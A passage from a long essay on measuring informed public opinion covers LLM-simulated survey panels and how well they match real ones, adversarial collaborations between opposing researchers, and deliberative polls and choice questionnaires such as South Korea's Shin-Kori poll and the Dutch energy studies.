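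The Korean result covers one policy and one pair of summaries, so it doesn't show that models generally agree when they are wrong, or that they are hostile to nuclear power. Two of the models began more favourable to the reactors than the panel was. The panel's 59% is the right benchmark for a simulation that is supposed to preview that panel, but it isn't the only correct opinion of an informed public, because other materials might have led the same people to a different view.

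### Briefings on politics and on pasta

*Before You Poll with LLMs* varies the information more directly. Wali and Tayyab used data from America in One Room, a 2019 event where 526 registered voters received balanced briefings and discussed policy. They described participants to five language models, using 13 attributes per person, and compared the models' answers with and without the briefings. For three of the models, they used only 100 participants.

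On five questions about the other party, the real participants became slightly less hostile, by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 10. Hostility fell five to seven times as much among simulated participants from Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3. It hardly changed among those from DeepSeek V3, and it rose by 0.50 among those from GPT-5.1. Policy questions matter more for an informed-opinion estimate, and GPT-5.1 did better on these, although its simulated participants still moved in the opposite direction from the real ones on 12 of 47.

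The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage because the real participants had also spent time with people from the other party, which can reduce hostility whatever the briefing says. They might have responded differently if they had only read the briefing.

A further test doesn't need the human data. Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefings with Wikipedia articles about the history of pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini, more than three times the fall among real participants after balanced briefings. If any text would have this effect, the political content accounts for a rise of 1.25 with GPT-5.1 and a fall of 0.61 with Gemini, compared with raw changes of +0.50 and −1.36. Anyone who reports a simulated information effect should therefore repeat the run with an irrelevant text of similar length.

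### The case for simulation

Some results are much better, such as those Cummins describes from Luke Hewitt and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did on average. Such experiments compare people who have seen different material, so predicting their results is closer to predicting the effect of informing the public than predicting an ordinary poll is. The predicted effects were too large, but an analyst can correct for that if the exaggeration is consistent. Even without a correction, a designer could use such predictions to estimate which of several draft briefings would sway readers most.

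Richer descriptions can also help. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites a project that gave models two-hour interviews with real people and reached 85% normalized accuracy on a major American survey. Normalized accuracy adjusts for people's inconsistency. If people repeat 80% of their answers when asked again later, a model that matches 68% of their answers scores 85%. Someone still has to conduct the interviews, but an analyst can then ask the simulated respondents new questions.

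Asking a model to estimate a group's answers directly may work better than having it answer as a member of the group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups of Americans. The model answered each question 20 times as a member of each group, and separately estimated what percentage of the group would choose each option. The direct estimate was closer to the results of a large real survey in 77% of 1,680 comparisons, and its errors were easier to predict in advance. The survey came out before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen summaries of the results.

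Simulated polls can also come fairly close to the accuracy of real ones in elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the parties across 14 races, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in showing that simulations do worse, but it still found a gap of only about 2 points.

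Opinion surveys seem to be harder to simulate. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pew's digital twins reproduced the views of real people poorly. The twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026), the political scientist James Bisbee similarly says that simulated data can match the average Democrat and Republican but not the range of views within each party.

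Jang and colleagues' simulated Koreans differed from real ones by an average of 31 points, nearly five times the average information effect that Althaus found. An information effect is the difference between two simulated figures, so an error that affects both equally would cancel out, and an analyst could in principle add the simulated effect to a real poll. This would have failed for Shin-Kori. Reading changed support by between −28 and +5 points in the six models and by +2 in the panel, so the errors before and after reading were far from equal.

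There is little evidence so far that newer models improve on this, though they may. Cummins found no advantage for newer models, and in Jang and colleagues' survey test, GPT-6-sol was no closer to real Koreans than GPT-4.1-mini was.

### Checks before anyone relies on the figures

Anyone who publishes a simulated figure should at least label it as simulated. Key (2026), in *It's kind of like magic*, describes how Axios published a statistic about public trust in doctors and nurses that came from Aaru, a company that polls simulated people. Axios did not initially disclose this.

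*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2025) proposes three inexpensive tests. The simulated average opinion should lie between the opinions of the groups being averaged. The answers should stay fairly stable after a minor update to the model. Differences between groups should match what knowledgeable people expect. None of the models tested passed all three, though these were older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

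The stability test is especially useful for a government, because a model update can change an official estimate even if nobody changes the specification. Neumann and colleagues cite a comparison in which two versions of GPT-3.5 gave different answers to 27% of multiple-choice opinion questions. Checking results against expectations works for familiar subjects, such as how men and women differ on abortion. For an informed public that nobody has observed, this test would let whoever supplies the expectations reject results they dislike.

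*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that a model can pass such tests and still make systematic errors. The paper favours collecting some human answers and using them to estimate and correct the model's errors, but warns that the gains may be modest. Cummins tried a related approach, choosing the best configuration using half of his real respondents and then testing it on the other half. With 85 people, the chosen configuration matched the first half almost perfectly, but in the second half it gave a correlation of −0.02 when the real figure was 0.36. In his second study, with 500 people, the chosen configuration's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.80.

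A designer should also show that the language model improves on simpler methods. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a study in which a standard statistical model did as well as the best simulated respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) recommends comparing simulations with simple baselines on several subjects.

Calibrating a simulation of informed opinion requires answers from people who have received the information. Deliberative polls and randomized experiments can supply those answers, but a government that needs several of them saves much less money than it hoped.

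Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated discussions to bring out arguments. Over three rounds, their agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Nobody has yet checked whether these reasons reflect what real groups think. But the two camps in the crime-reporting example could read such a list before writing their knowledge tests, add any fact they had both overlooked, and ignore the rest.

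## How opponents design a test together

So far, the two camps in the crime-reporting example have each written their own knowledge test and left an analyst to compare the results. They could instead write one together, in what researchers call an *adversarial collaboration*. People who disagree design a study jointly, and they settle the test and each side's predictions before anyone sees the data.

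Designing a test together differs from other ways of handling disagreement mainly because critics get involved before the study is run. Peer reviewers usually see a study afterwards, so they can ask for another analysis but can't change what respondents were asked. In a published debate, each side attacks the other's finished work. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* quotes the psychologist who coined the term "adversarial collaboration", Daniel Kahneman, who was appalled by how rarely anyone in these debates admits an error. A balanced committee brings opponents together early, but it usually reviews existing evidence, and its members can compromise on a report's wording without risking a result that proves one of them wrong. In the many-team projects described earlier, analysts worked separately, so nobody had to accept an opponent's choices.

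### From goal setting to the Linda problem

In the 1980s, the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez disagreed about whether people perform better when they help to set their own goals. Latham's experiments suggested that it made little difference, and Erez's suggested that it mattered. As SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best* recounts, they read each other's studies and met with a mediator, Edwin Locke, to list every difference that might explain their conflicting results. They considered how important the tasks seemed, whether people discussed goals in groups, and whether it mattered that Erez worked in Israel and Latham in North America. They then designed experiments together, and each directed two.

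The main cause was the instructions. Latham's experimenters thanked people, explained the task and described the goal as difficult but attainable. Erez's only told them what score to reach and how long they had. People given a goal in Latham's friendlier way did as well as people who had helped to set it. Published articles often leave out such details, so an outsider listing the choices made in the two sets of studies could easily have missed the one that mattered most. The 1988 paper also disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and ended with separate comments from all three researchers.

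In *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman traces his first attempt at the method to a disagreement with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman named the method in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001). They presented it as new, then acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Locke and his two antagonists had used it earlier.

Their dispute was about Linda, an imaginary philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most people judge her more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people judged by how well each description resembled Linda. Ralph Hertwig thought many of them read "and" as adding two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He predicted the error would disappear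 if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda "are bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". Kahneman predicted it would remain.

Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Separate groups of students gave the two estimates, and the three experiments varied the number of unrelated "filler" questions, such as how many of the women were schoolteachers.

| Filler questions | Average estimate, bank tellers | Average estimate, bank tellers who are also feminists |
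|---|---|---|
| One | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Five | 14.3 | 22.8 |

Their rules allowed each side one follow-up. Hertwig had proposed removing the fillers and Kahneman had proposed adding more, and each got the result he wanted from his own follow-up. Nobody had expected the fillers to matter so much, and Hertwig concluded that a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different ones. A knowledge quiz works differently, but the people writing one should also be wary of items that neither camp argued about.

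Each man admitted that his explanation had limits, but they still disagreed at the end. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* and sided mostly with Kahneman.

Philip Tetlock and Cory Clark have since promoted the method through the Adversarial Collaboration Project at the University of Pennsylvania. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports what 29 participants in 13 projects thought of the experience. About 34% said someone had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Still, 27 of the 29 said they would do it again.

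This sample makes the method look better because nobody who had abandoned a project replied. The comments from three arbiters are more useful for judging designer discretion. The arbiters could see what each team would have done alone, and thought those choices could have led the teams to report contradictory results with confidence.

### The procedure

The steps below follow the protocol that Mellers and her co-authors published, in a slightly different order.

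1. The two sides write a description of their disagreement that both accept.
2. They choose an arbiter whom both trust. The arbiter settles arguments about the design, collects the data and keeps control of it.
3. They agree on a test in detail, including whom to study, what to ask and how to analyse the answers.
4. Each side writes down what it expects to find, what result would change its mind at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it didn't expect. The arbiter keeps these statements.
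5. The arbiter runs the study. Each side may then propose one follow-up, since people who dislike a result quickly think of something wrong with the test.
6. They publish together. The arbiter reports the results and any agreed conclusions, and each side adds its own comments, at a length agreed in advance.

If one side refuses to cooperate after seeing the results, the arbiter can publish with the other side and explain what happened. A government should insist on this rule, because the losing side could otherwise easily block publication of an estimate it dislikes.

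### Income and happiness

In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levels off. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it keeps rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Deaton used more than 450,000 responses to yes-or-no questions about the previous day. Killingsworth asked 33,391 employed American adults, through their phones, to rate how they felt at that moment on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good".

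In *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), both sides began by agreeing that Killingsworth's measure was better. They also accepted that the levelling-off in the older survey was real, so it should appear somewhere in his data too. They guessed that it was confined to an unhappy minority.

Killingsworth reanalysed his data on either side of $100,000, roughly the old threshold after inflation. At the 15th percentile of happiness, happiness rose with income less than a fifth as steeply above $100,000 as below it, and the slope above it was statistically indistinguishable from flat. The median kept rising at a similar rate, and at the 85th percentile the rise became steeper. All these effects are small. Median happiness differed by only about five points out of 100 between households with incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

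Both men admitted an error. Most people had given the happiest answers to Kahneman's questions, so the answers could be used to identify unhappy people but not to distinguish fairly happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had looked only at averages and missed the different patterns that the averages hid. This is the clearest change of mind in the three cases. But Deaton took no part, and according to a note in the paper, readers shouldn't assume that he agrees.

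Outsiders then criticised assumptions that both sides had shared. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the researchers had taken the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When he estimated the shape from the data, a straight line fit about as well, and any levelling-off came only after $200,000, where there were few people. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, argues for a plateau at around $200,000.

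Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object to the claim that more money stops helping "the unhappy group" after $100,000, because the data compare different people at different incomes rather than following unhappy people as they got richer. The objection applies equally to the regression method for informed opinion, but if both camps in the crime-reporting example were using that method, neither would have much reason to challenge it.

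### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to *integrated information theory*, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and it is probably mainly towards the back of the brain. According to *global neuronal workspace theory*, consciousness arises when the brain broadcasts information widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this. Leading proponents of both, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch for the first and Stanislas Dehaene for the second, signed the agreed design, published as Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

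*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. The researchers recorded brain activity with scanners or, in 34 patients, with electrodes inside the skull. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data, using pass and fail criteria that everyone had agreed in advance.

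| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | Mainly at the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | Both areas revealed faces versus objects, but mostly only the back revealed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while the image stays on screen? | Activity at the back continues | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the image appears and again when it disappears | Some activity at the back continued, but none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of responses |
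| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Visual and prefrontal areas, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory, though another gave the workspace theory some support |

The opponents agreed on the instrument in unusual detail, but they agreed to test only where in the brain each theory places consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues explain that the mathematical or computational core of each theory is hard to test directly, and that proponents could respond to bad results by revising the brain areas and keeping the core. *(Dis)confirming theories of consciousness and their predictions* calls all three predictions "quite peripheral". Opponents may find it easiest to agree on a test that puts little of either side's position at risk.

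The agreement also didn't bind anyone outside it. In September 2023, after the consortium announced its first results, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that treated it as a leading theory. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to give a verdict on the theories, and proponents of the workspace theory published their own reading of the data. Neither side seems to have given up its theory, and Isch and colleagues know of no adversarial collaboration in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

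But the opponents are still working together. Tononi and Koch co-wrote *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which sets out tests of the same theories in monkeys and mice.

### The risk from AI

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, published an adversarial collaboration between 22 people on whether AI might cause an existential catastrophe. This meant human extinction or something comparably bad. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, gave a median probability of 20% by 2100. The sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, gave 0.12%.

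For their test, the groups looked for forecasting questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. They could agree on how to word such questions, but one of the best was expected to close the gap between them by only about 1 percentage point out of 20. Neither group moved much towards the other. Their forecasts are now old, but the difficulty of finding a decisive near-term test could arise in any dispute about the distant future.

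The gap between the groups also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked about a wider set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. A designer could have made the groups look bitterly divided or nearly in agreement by reporting only one of the two questions.

### Writing a knowledge test item by item

Adversarial collaboration is hard to use in policy disputes. Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell have argued that it is most feasible where it is least needed, among people who already share standards of evidence and respect each other. It is least feasible when the camps have ties to politicians who treat any concession as weakness. The camps in the crime-reporting example may well have such ties, so they need a procedure that produces something useful even if they agree on very little.

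Suppose each camp proposes 15 questions, with a source for every answer and a sentence on why someone deciding about crime reporting would need to know it. The other camp may challenge any item as false or slanted. A challenge that an item is false has to include better evidence. "Slanted" needs a narrow definition, such as wording that hides an assumption that determines the answer. An item isn't slanted just because its answer helps the other side, since most facts worth asking about help one side.

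The question on false alarms shows how a challenge could improve a question. Its correct answer was that about 99% of flagged conversations are innocent. Supporters could object that company staff would check the conversations before calling the police. If the staff cleared 95% of the innocent conversations and none of the guilty ones, about 83% of those reaching the police would still be innocent. Both figures are correct, so the opponents could add "before anyone checks them" to the question or ask about both stages.

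The arbiter won't be able to resolve some other challenges with evidence. Suppose supporters want to ask which professions already have a duty to report suspected crimes. Opponents might accept the answer but object that the question leads people to think of a chatbot as a kind of teacher or doctor. The item then goes into a separate version of the test.

Suppose the camps agree on 12 items, and supporters and opponents each add six disputed ones. Every respondent answers all 24, so the analyst can calculate an estimate for each version of the test from the same people. The camps also agree on the sample, the policy question, the threshold and the statistical model, because otherwise they would argue about those instead. Each camp then predicts informed support under each version. The figures below are invented.

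| Version | Supporters predict | Opponents predict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed items only | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| Agreed items and supporters' items | 57% | 48% | 54% |
| Agreed items and opponents' items | 52% | 42% | 46% |
| All items | 55% | 45% | 49% |

Each camp expected to win under every version, including its opponents', and each was wrong. Supporters thought that people who understood the dangers would still favour reporting, and they now have evidence against that. They can't say they always knew the opponents' items were rigged, because they predicted 52% with those items included.

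Suppose instead that both camps had predicted 54% with the supporters' items and 46% with the opponents'. They would then agree about the effect of each kind of knowledge and disagree only about which kind people ought to have. The predictions would still be worth collecting, because the government would learn from them, before paying for the survey, that the dispute was about values.

### When vetoes leave only trivia

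If each camp can strike items without giving a reason, the two camps can remove every question about a fact that affects support. Suppose that, of the 30 proposed questions, ten cover facts that raise support among people who know them, ten cover facts that lower it, and ten cover facts that make no difference. Supporters strike the ten that lower support, and opponents strike the ten that raise it. The remaining ten might cover which minister is responsible for AI, or when the first popular chatbot came out.

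The camps could probably guess which items to strike, since each side in the economics and Brexit quizzes tended to do worse on questions that challenged its views. Without the influential facts, the estimate would probably stay near the reported 49%, and the government might conclude that information makes no difference. That would suit opponents of reporting, who already have a narrow lead. The side ahead in the ordinary poll therefore has the most to gain from vetoes.

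Trivial items can bias the estimate too. Barabas and colleagues found that educated people are more likely to know general facts about government, so the model's estimate of information's effect might include the effects of anything else about these people that it doesn't control for.

One fix is to limit the number of strikes, as some courts do when they let lawyers reject a few jurors without explanation. If each camp proposes 15 questions and can strike five of the other's, at least ten from each side remain. But this is unfair to a camp whose case depends on a few strong facts. If the opponents' best argument is about false alarms and they have five questions on it, supporters can remove the whole subject, while supporters with 15 unrelated facts would lose only a third of their case.

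The camps could also trade, each accepting one of the other's items in return for getting one of its own accepted. That would keep either side from emptying the test, but it would guarantee an equal number of items from each side even if one had far fewer relevant facts. Carl's warning about balanced quizzes applies here too.

A more direct repair is for the organisers to tell randomly chosen people one fact each and keep the facts that noticeably change support in either direction. Gilens used experiments of this kind to study the effect of policy-specific facts. Testing facts this way would remove trivia without asking either camp, but it is expensive. An experiment needs about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change, so testing 30 facts would take nearly 50,000 people. A misleading item can also change opinions, so the camps would still need to challenge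 each other's wording.

The best default is probably to require a reason for every challenge and to move disputed items into separate versions of the survey instead of deleting them. The arbiter would still have to rule on what counts as slanted, but a bad ruling would do less damage because the item would stay in the survey. A camp would also gain little from a frivolous challenge, since the government would still see the result with the item included. However, the government may receive two conflicting figures where it wanted one. It could then pay for experiments on the few disputed items that change which side has the majority.

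## Letting opposed camps write the information given to the public

The two camps could write the information itself rather than a knowledge test, give it to a sample of citizens and record what those citizens want afterwards. Governments and researchers have done something close to this since the 1980s. These citizens' answers replace the regression method's assumption about how people's preferences change when they learn more, but someone still has to choose the facts, the speakers and the options.

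### Advisory committees in deliberative polls

A deliberative poll usually brings its sample together for a weekend. In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) explain how the organisers try to keep the information fair. The organisers send participants a briefing document with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of people with a stake in the issue typically checks it for balance and accuracy first. At the event, participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and agree on questions for panels of experts and policymakers with competing views. The board often supervises the choice of panellists too.

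The organisers, or whoever commissions the poll, normally appoint the board. In the late 1990s, for example, several Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls on how to meet future demand. Their advisory groups, which included consumer advocates, environmentalists and large customers, reviewed both the questionnaire and the briefing.

A board that checks a draft has less influence than one that writes it. Members of a checking board can object to a false or slanted sentence, but only after the author has chosen the arguments and their order. Some polls don't involve the camps in drafting. Stanford Magazine's *Meet the Deliberative Poll* reports that two outside organizations, the Kettering Foundation and the National Issues Forums Institute, designed nonpartisan materials for an early online poll.

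The organisers also have to fix the wording of the survey questions before participants have learned anything, because they ask the same questions before and after the event. If the discussion leads people to a view that none of the listed answers fits, the figures won't show it.

Fishkin and Luskin report statistically significant net changes in opinion on well over half of the policy questions they have asked. In Australia in 1999, support for becoming a republic rose by 16 points, and the share of participants who knew how a prime minister could remove the proposed president rose from 16% to 73%. In Denmark in 2000, opinion on the euro hardly changed, presumably because Danes already knew a lot about the EU after six referendums.

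The participants who ended up knowing the most accounted for a disproportionate share of the net change in opinion. This suggests that people were responding to information and not just to social pressure. But other materials might have led the same people to different conclusions, so Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* claims too much when it describes the changes as the conclusions the public would reach with more information and engagement.

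### Two camps and two reactors

The camps had a larger role in the Shin-Kori poll. President Moon Jae-in had promised during his campaign to scrap the two reactors, but construction was 28.8% complete and the public was divided, according to *Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia* (2018). In June 2017 he set up a committee to run a deliberative poll. World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units* reports that the company building the reactors suspended work for three months and expected this to cost about 100 billion won ($88 million).

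The government chose committee members from outside the nuclear dispute and let each camp object to names on a shortlist. The camp that wanted to resume construction came mainly from the nuclear industry and university engineering departments, while a coalition of civic and environmental groups wanted to halt it. Each camp wrote its own case for the booklet that panel members studied, recorded lectures for them, and supplied speakers for the final three-day session.

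This arrangement gave the camps more to argue about than an advisory board has. In September 2017 the halt campaign threatened to withdraw over the way the booklet was taking shape and over researchers from state-funded institutes speaking for the resume camp, which protested against attempts to restrict those researchers. Both camps had a point, since researchers whose institutes depend on nuclear power aren't neutral, but a debate about reactors without the people who study them would be badly informed. An organiser who lets each camp choose its own speakers avoids ruling on who is neutral, though the camp with more money and staff will have more experts to choose from.

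The committee first interviewed 20,006 people by telephone, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*. It then drew a panel from them that matched their mix of sex, age and initial opinion, and 471 people stayed to the end. The committee's published figures are below. Jang and colleagues used the last column, up to the third row, as the benchmark for their simulated panel.

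| Survey | Resume | Halt | Undecided | Resume, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before information | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| After study materials | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% | 59.3% |
| After the three-day session | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% | 59.2% |
| Final question, no undecided option | 59.5% | 40.5% | – | 59.5% |

The committee's chairman, Kim Ji-hyung, told reporters that members had become "increasingly convinced" that construction should resume, and that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their views. Jung (2017) adds in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the margin was larger than many had expected.

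Kim was right that support for resuming rose, by almost 21 points across the whole panel. But support for halting also rose, by almost 12 points, because nearly all the undecided members made up their minds. On balance they split about 64 to 36 in favour of resuming, close to the split among people who had taken a side at the start. The information effect is 21 points if an analyst counts everyone and 2 points if only those who took a side are counted. Both calculations are correct, and a government could use the first to say that information transformed opinion or the second to say that it made little difference.

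The poll is weak evidence on whether the camps' materials determined the result, because resuming construction was already ahead before anyone read the booklet and every member received the same one. It is better evidence that losers can accept a process of this kind. The result went against Moon's own promise, but World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision* reports that he accepted it and asked the promise's supporters to do the same. His spokesman called the debate "fair", according to Aju Daily. Moon had appointed the committee, but given the result, it would be hard to argue that he had rigged the materials to get the answer he wanted.

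The committee also asked about nuclear power in general, and a little over half of the panel still wanted South Korea to rely on it less (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2017). Many members therefore seem to have wanted to finish these two reactors and reduce nuclear power later, which neither camp was campaigning for. Without this question, readers could easily have taken the 59.5% as a vote for nuclear power.

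### The Dutch choice questionnaire

The Netherlands had tried something similar, at least in design. In the early 1980s its government organised a national debate on nuclear power because opposition outside parliament was strong. The steering committee that ran the debate had members from parties with different positions. It consulted action groups and other organisations and held public hearings on disputed points.

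In *An instrument for collecting informed opinions*, Neijens, De Ridder and Saris (1992) describe the questionnaire they designed for this debate. In May 1983, interviewers gave it to 1,574 people, who had a week to fill it in at home. They had to pick three of six ways to supply electricity: more natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power or wind, or a programme of energy conservation. The designers set the quantities so that any three would supply enough energy.

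A card for each option listed six to nine consequences, such as effects on prices, health and the environment. The consequences came from the steering committee's interim report, which set out what the population considered relevant and how each option performed. The committee approved the final wording. Where experts disagreed about a consequence, the card gave their differing opinions and, on the back, explained the background to the disagreement.

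Printing both views is a good way to handle disagreement because readers can see that the experts are divided. A compromise figure that no expert believed would have hidden that division. This resembles moving disputed quiz items into a separate version of the test, except that here one text contains both views. The committee still had to decide which disagreements were serious enough to print.

Respondents said whether each consequence was an advantage, a disadvantage or unimportant, and rated its size. They added up their ratings for each option before choosing. About 81% completed every task, and they were slightly younger and better educated than those who didn't. Of those who finished, 68% chose the three options that their own ratings favoured. Someone choosing at random would do so 5% of the time, because there are 20 possible combinations.

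An experiment by Neijens separated the effects of these steps. Among people given no information, 37% made a choice consistent with the ratings they gave afterwards. The figure was 48% for people who read the information as an article, 57% for those who rated each consequence as they read, and 68% for those who also added up their ratings. Most of the improvement therefore came from rating the consequences and adding up the ratings. Unlike a civics quiz, the questionnaire models a public that both knows more and weighs consequences one at a time. Some people would reject that way of deciding, for instance because they think one consequence should rule out an option. In *Keuze-enquête met informatiebeoordeling*, the Dutch psychologist Charles Vlek disputed the evidence for the method and recommended further experiments.

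The debate's final report found that most people opposed new nuclear plants, but in 1985 the government decided to build more anyway. It shelved the plan only after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

### Choosing the facts about carbon storage

Dutch researchers later used the method to study carbon capture and storage, the trapping and burying of carbon dioxide from burning fuel. In an ordinary survey, between 60% and 91% of respondents, depending on the technology, said they hadn't heard of it, but most graded it anyway. When the researchers asked again within 12 minutes, the first grades explained only 9% of the variation in the second. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen (2006), in *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture*, call such answers "pseudo-opinions" and consider them worthless for predicting what people will think later. These results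 are a strong argument for informing people before asking them.

The researchers prepared the information in five steps.

1. Three leading experts helped them define the question and pick six technologies.
2. Fourteen experts described the consequences. They came from ministries, universities, research institutes, a gas producer and an environmental group, among others.
3. Experts checked the combined document, including a list of statements that conflicted, and marked the facts they thought ordinary people needed.
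4. Psychologists rewrote the material in plain language, and the researchers tested it on teenagers and then on about 100 adults.
5. A separate committee of experts reviewed the text and judged it valid, impartial and even-handed.

Most of the experts' information didn't fit, because the researchers wanted an average person to finish in an hour, which left about five minutes and one page for each technology. They left out consequences that all six technologies shared, as well as anything a technology would leave unchanged. They reasoned that if readers see extra deaths in mines listed under coal and the absence of those deaths listed under gas, they count the same fact twice. This is reasonable, but it disadvantages a technology whose main attraction is that little would change.

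Some uncertainty stayed in the text, where respondents read that underground storage space for one technology would last at least 50 years and possibly 250. The review committee thought the balance of good and bad points for a technology that extracts methane from coal beds differed from what its members expected, and the researchers altered the text. That technology later received the lowest average grade of the six, 5.94 out of 10. Nobody gave the original text to a comparison group, so it is impossible to say whether the alteration affected the grade.

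The 995 respondents gave the six technologies average grades between 5.94 and 6.51, where 6 is a bare pass in Dutch schools. At most 6.4% found any of them unacceptable. In *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, their summary of the study, de Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009) conclude that informed people would probably accept all six. They warn that all six involved carbon storage, and that grades might change if people could compare it with wind or nuclear power.

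A later questionnaire offered that comparison by asking people about two carbon storage options alongside wind, biomass, nuclear power and two energy efficiency options. *Informed public opinion in the Netherlands* reports average grades of 5.3 and 5.9 for the carbon storage options, which people rarely rejected but seldom chose among their three favourites. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because the first asked how to cut emissions by 20% and the second by 50%. Still, even if every fact in both questionnaires were accurate, the first would suggest to a minister that the public accepts carbon storage, while the second would suggest that it prefers other options.

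### What happens when the briefing changes

The best way to find out how much it matters who writes a briefing is to give randomly chosen people different versions. Van der Salm, van Knippenberg and Daamen did this with six energy options in *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997). One version described coal with carbon removal more favourably and natural gas less favourably, and the other did the reverse. People chose each of these two options more often when its description was more favourable, and the differences were statistically significant.

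That is partly reassuring, because it shows that people used the information, but it also shows that whoever writes the descriptions can change the result. De Best-Waldhober and colleagues thought it would be very hard to change the public's verdict on a technology by changing a single consequence, because no one consequence was closely related to the overall grades. For the technology with the highest grade, a gas fuel cell, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.38. The two findings are compatible because the experiment changed several descriptions at once, and a camp that wanted to slant a briefing would probably change several too.

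A 2004 American survey gives an idea of how large the effects can be. Curry and three colleagues asked 1,205 people to choose the best way to produce electricity while addressing global warming, and told about half of them how some options would affect prices and emissions.

| Preferred option | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 49% | 25% |
| Carbon capture and storage | 6% | 16% |

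Support for renewables was about half as high among people who had the extra facts. This shows what an advocate of renewables could gain by keeping prices out of a briefing, and why the other camp would insist on including them. But the experiment compares some information with none, so it doesn't show what effect two rival briefings would have.

Evidence about speakers is weaker. In a British study, two citizens' panels with eight and nine members met five times to hear experts on carbon storage. One panel became more favourable to the technology after learning about it, then less favourable after an independent academic gave a critical presentation. The study had few participants and no comparison group, so it is only a hint that the choice and order of speakers matter.

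The evidence is thin. Organisers could test rival briefings during a real exercise, but a deliberative poll usually has too few participants. If the Shin-Kori committee had split its 471 members between two booklets, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the booklets moved support about 13 points apart. With the 1,574 people who received the 1983 questionnaire, a gap of about 7 points would be enough. A government could therefore test the camps' drafts in a large written survey first and bring people together afterwards. If both versions led to the same majority, the camps could stop arguing about the wording.

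### Positions that neither camp holds

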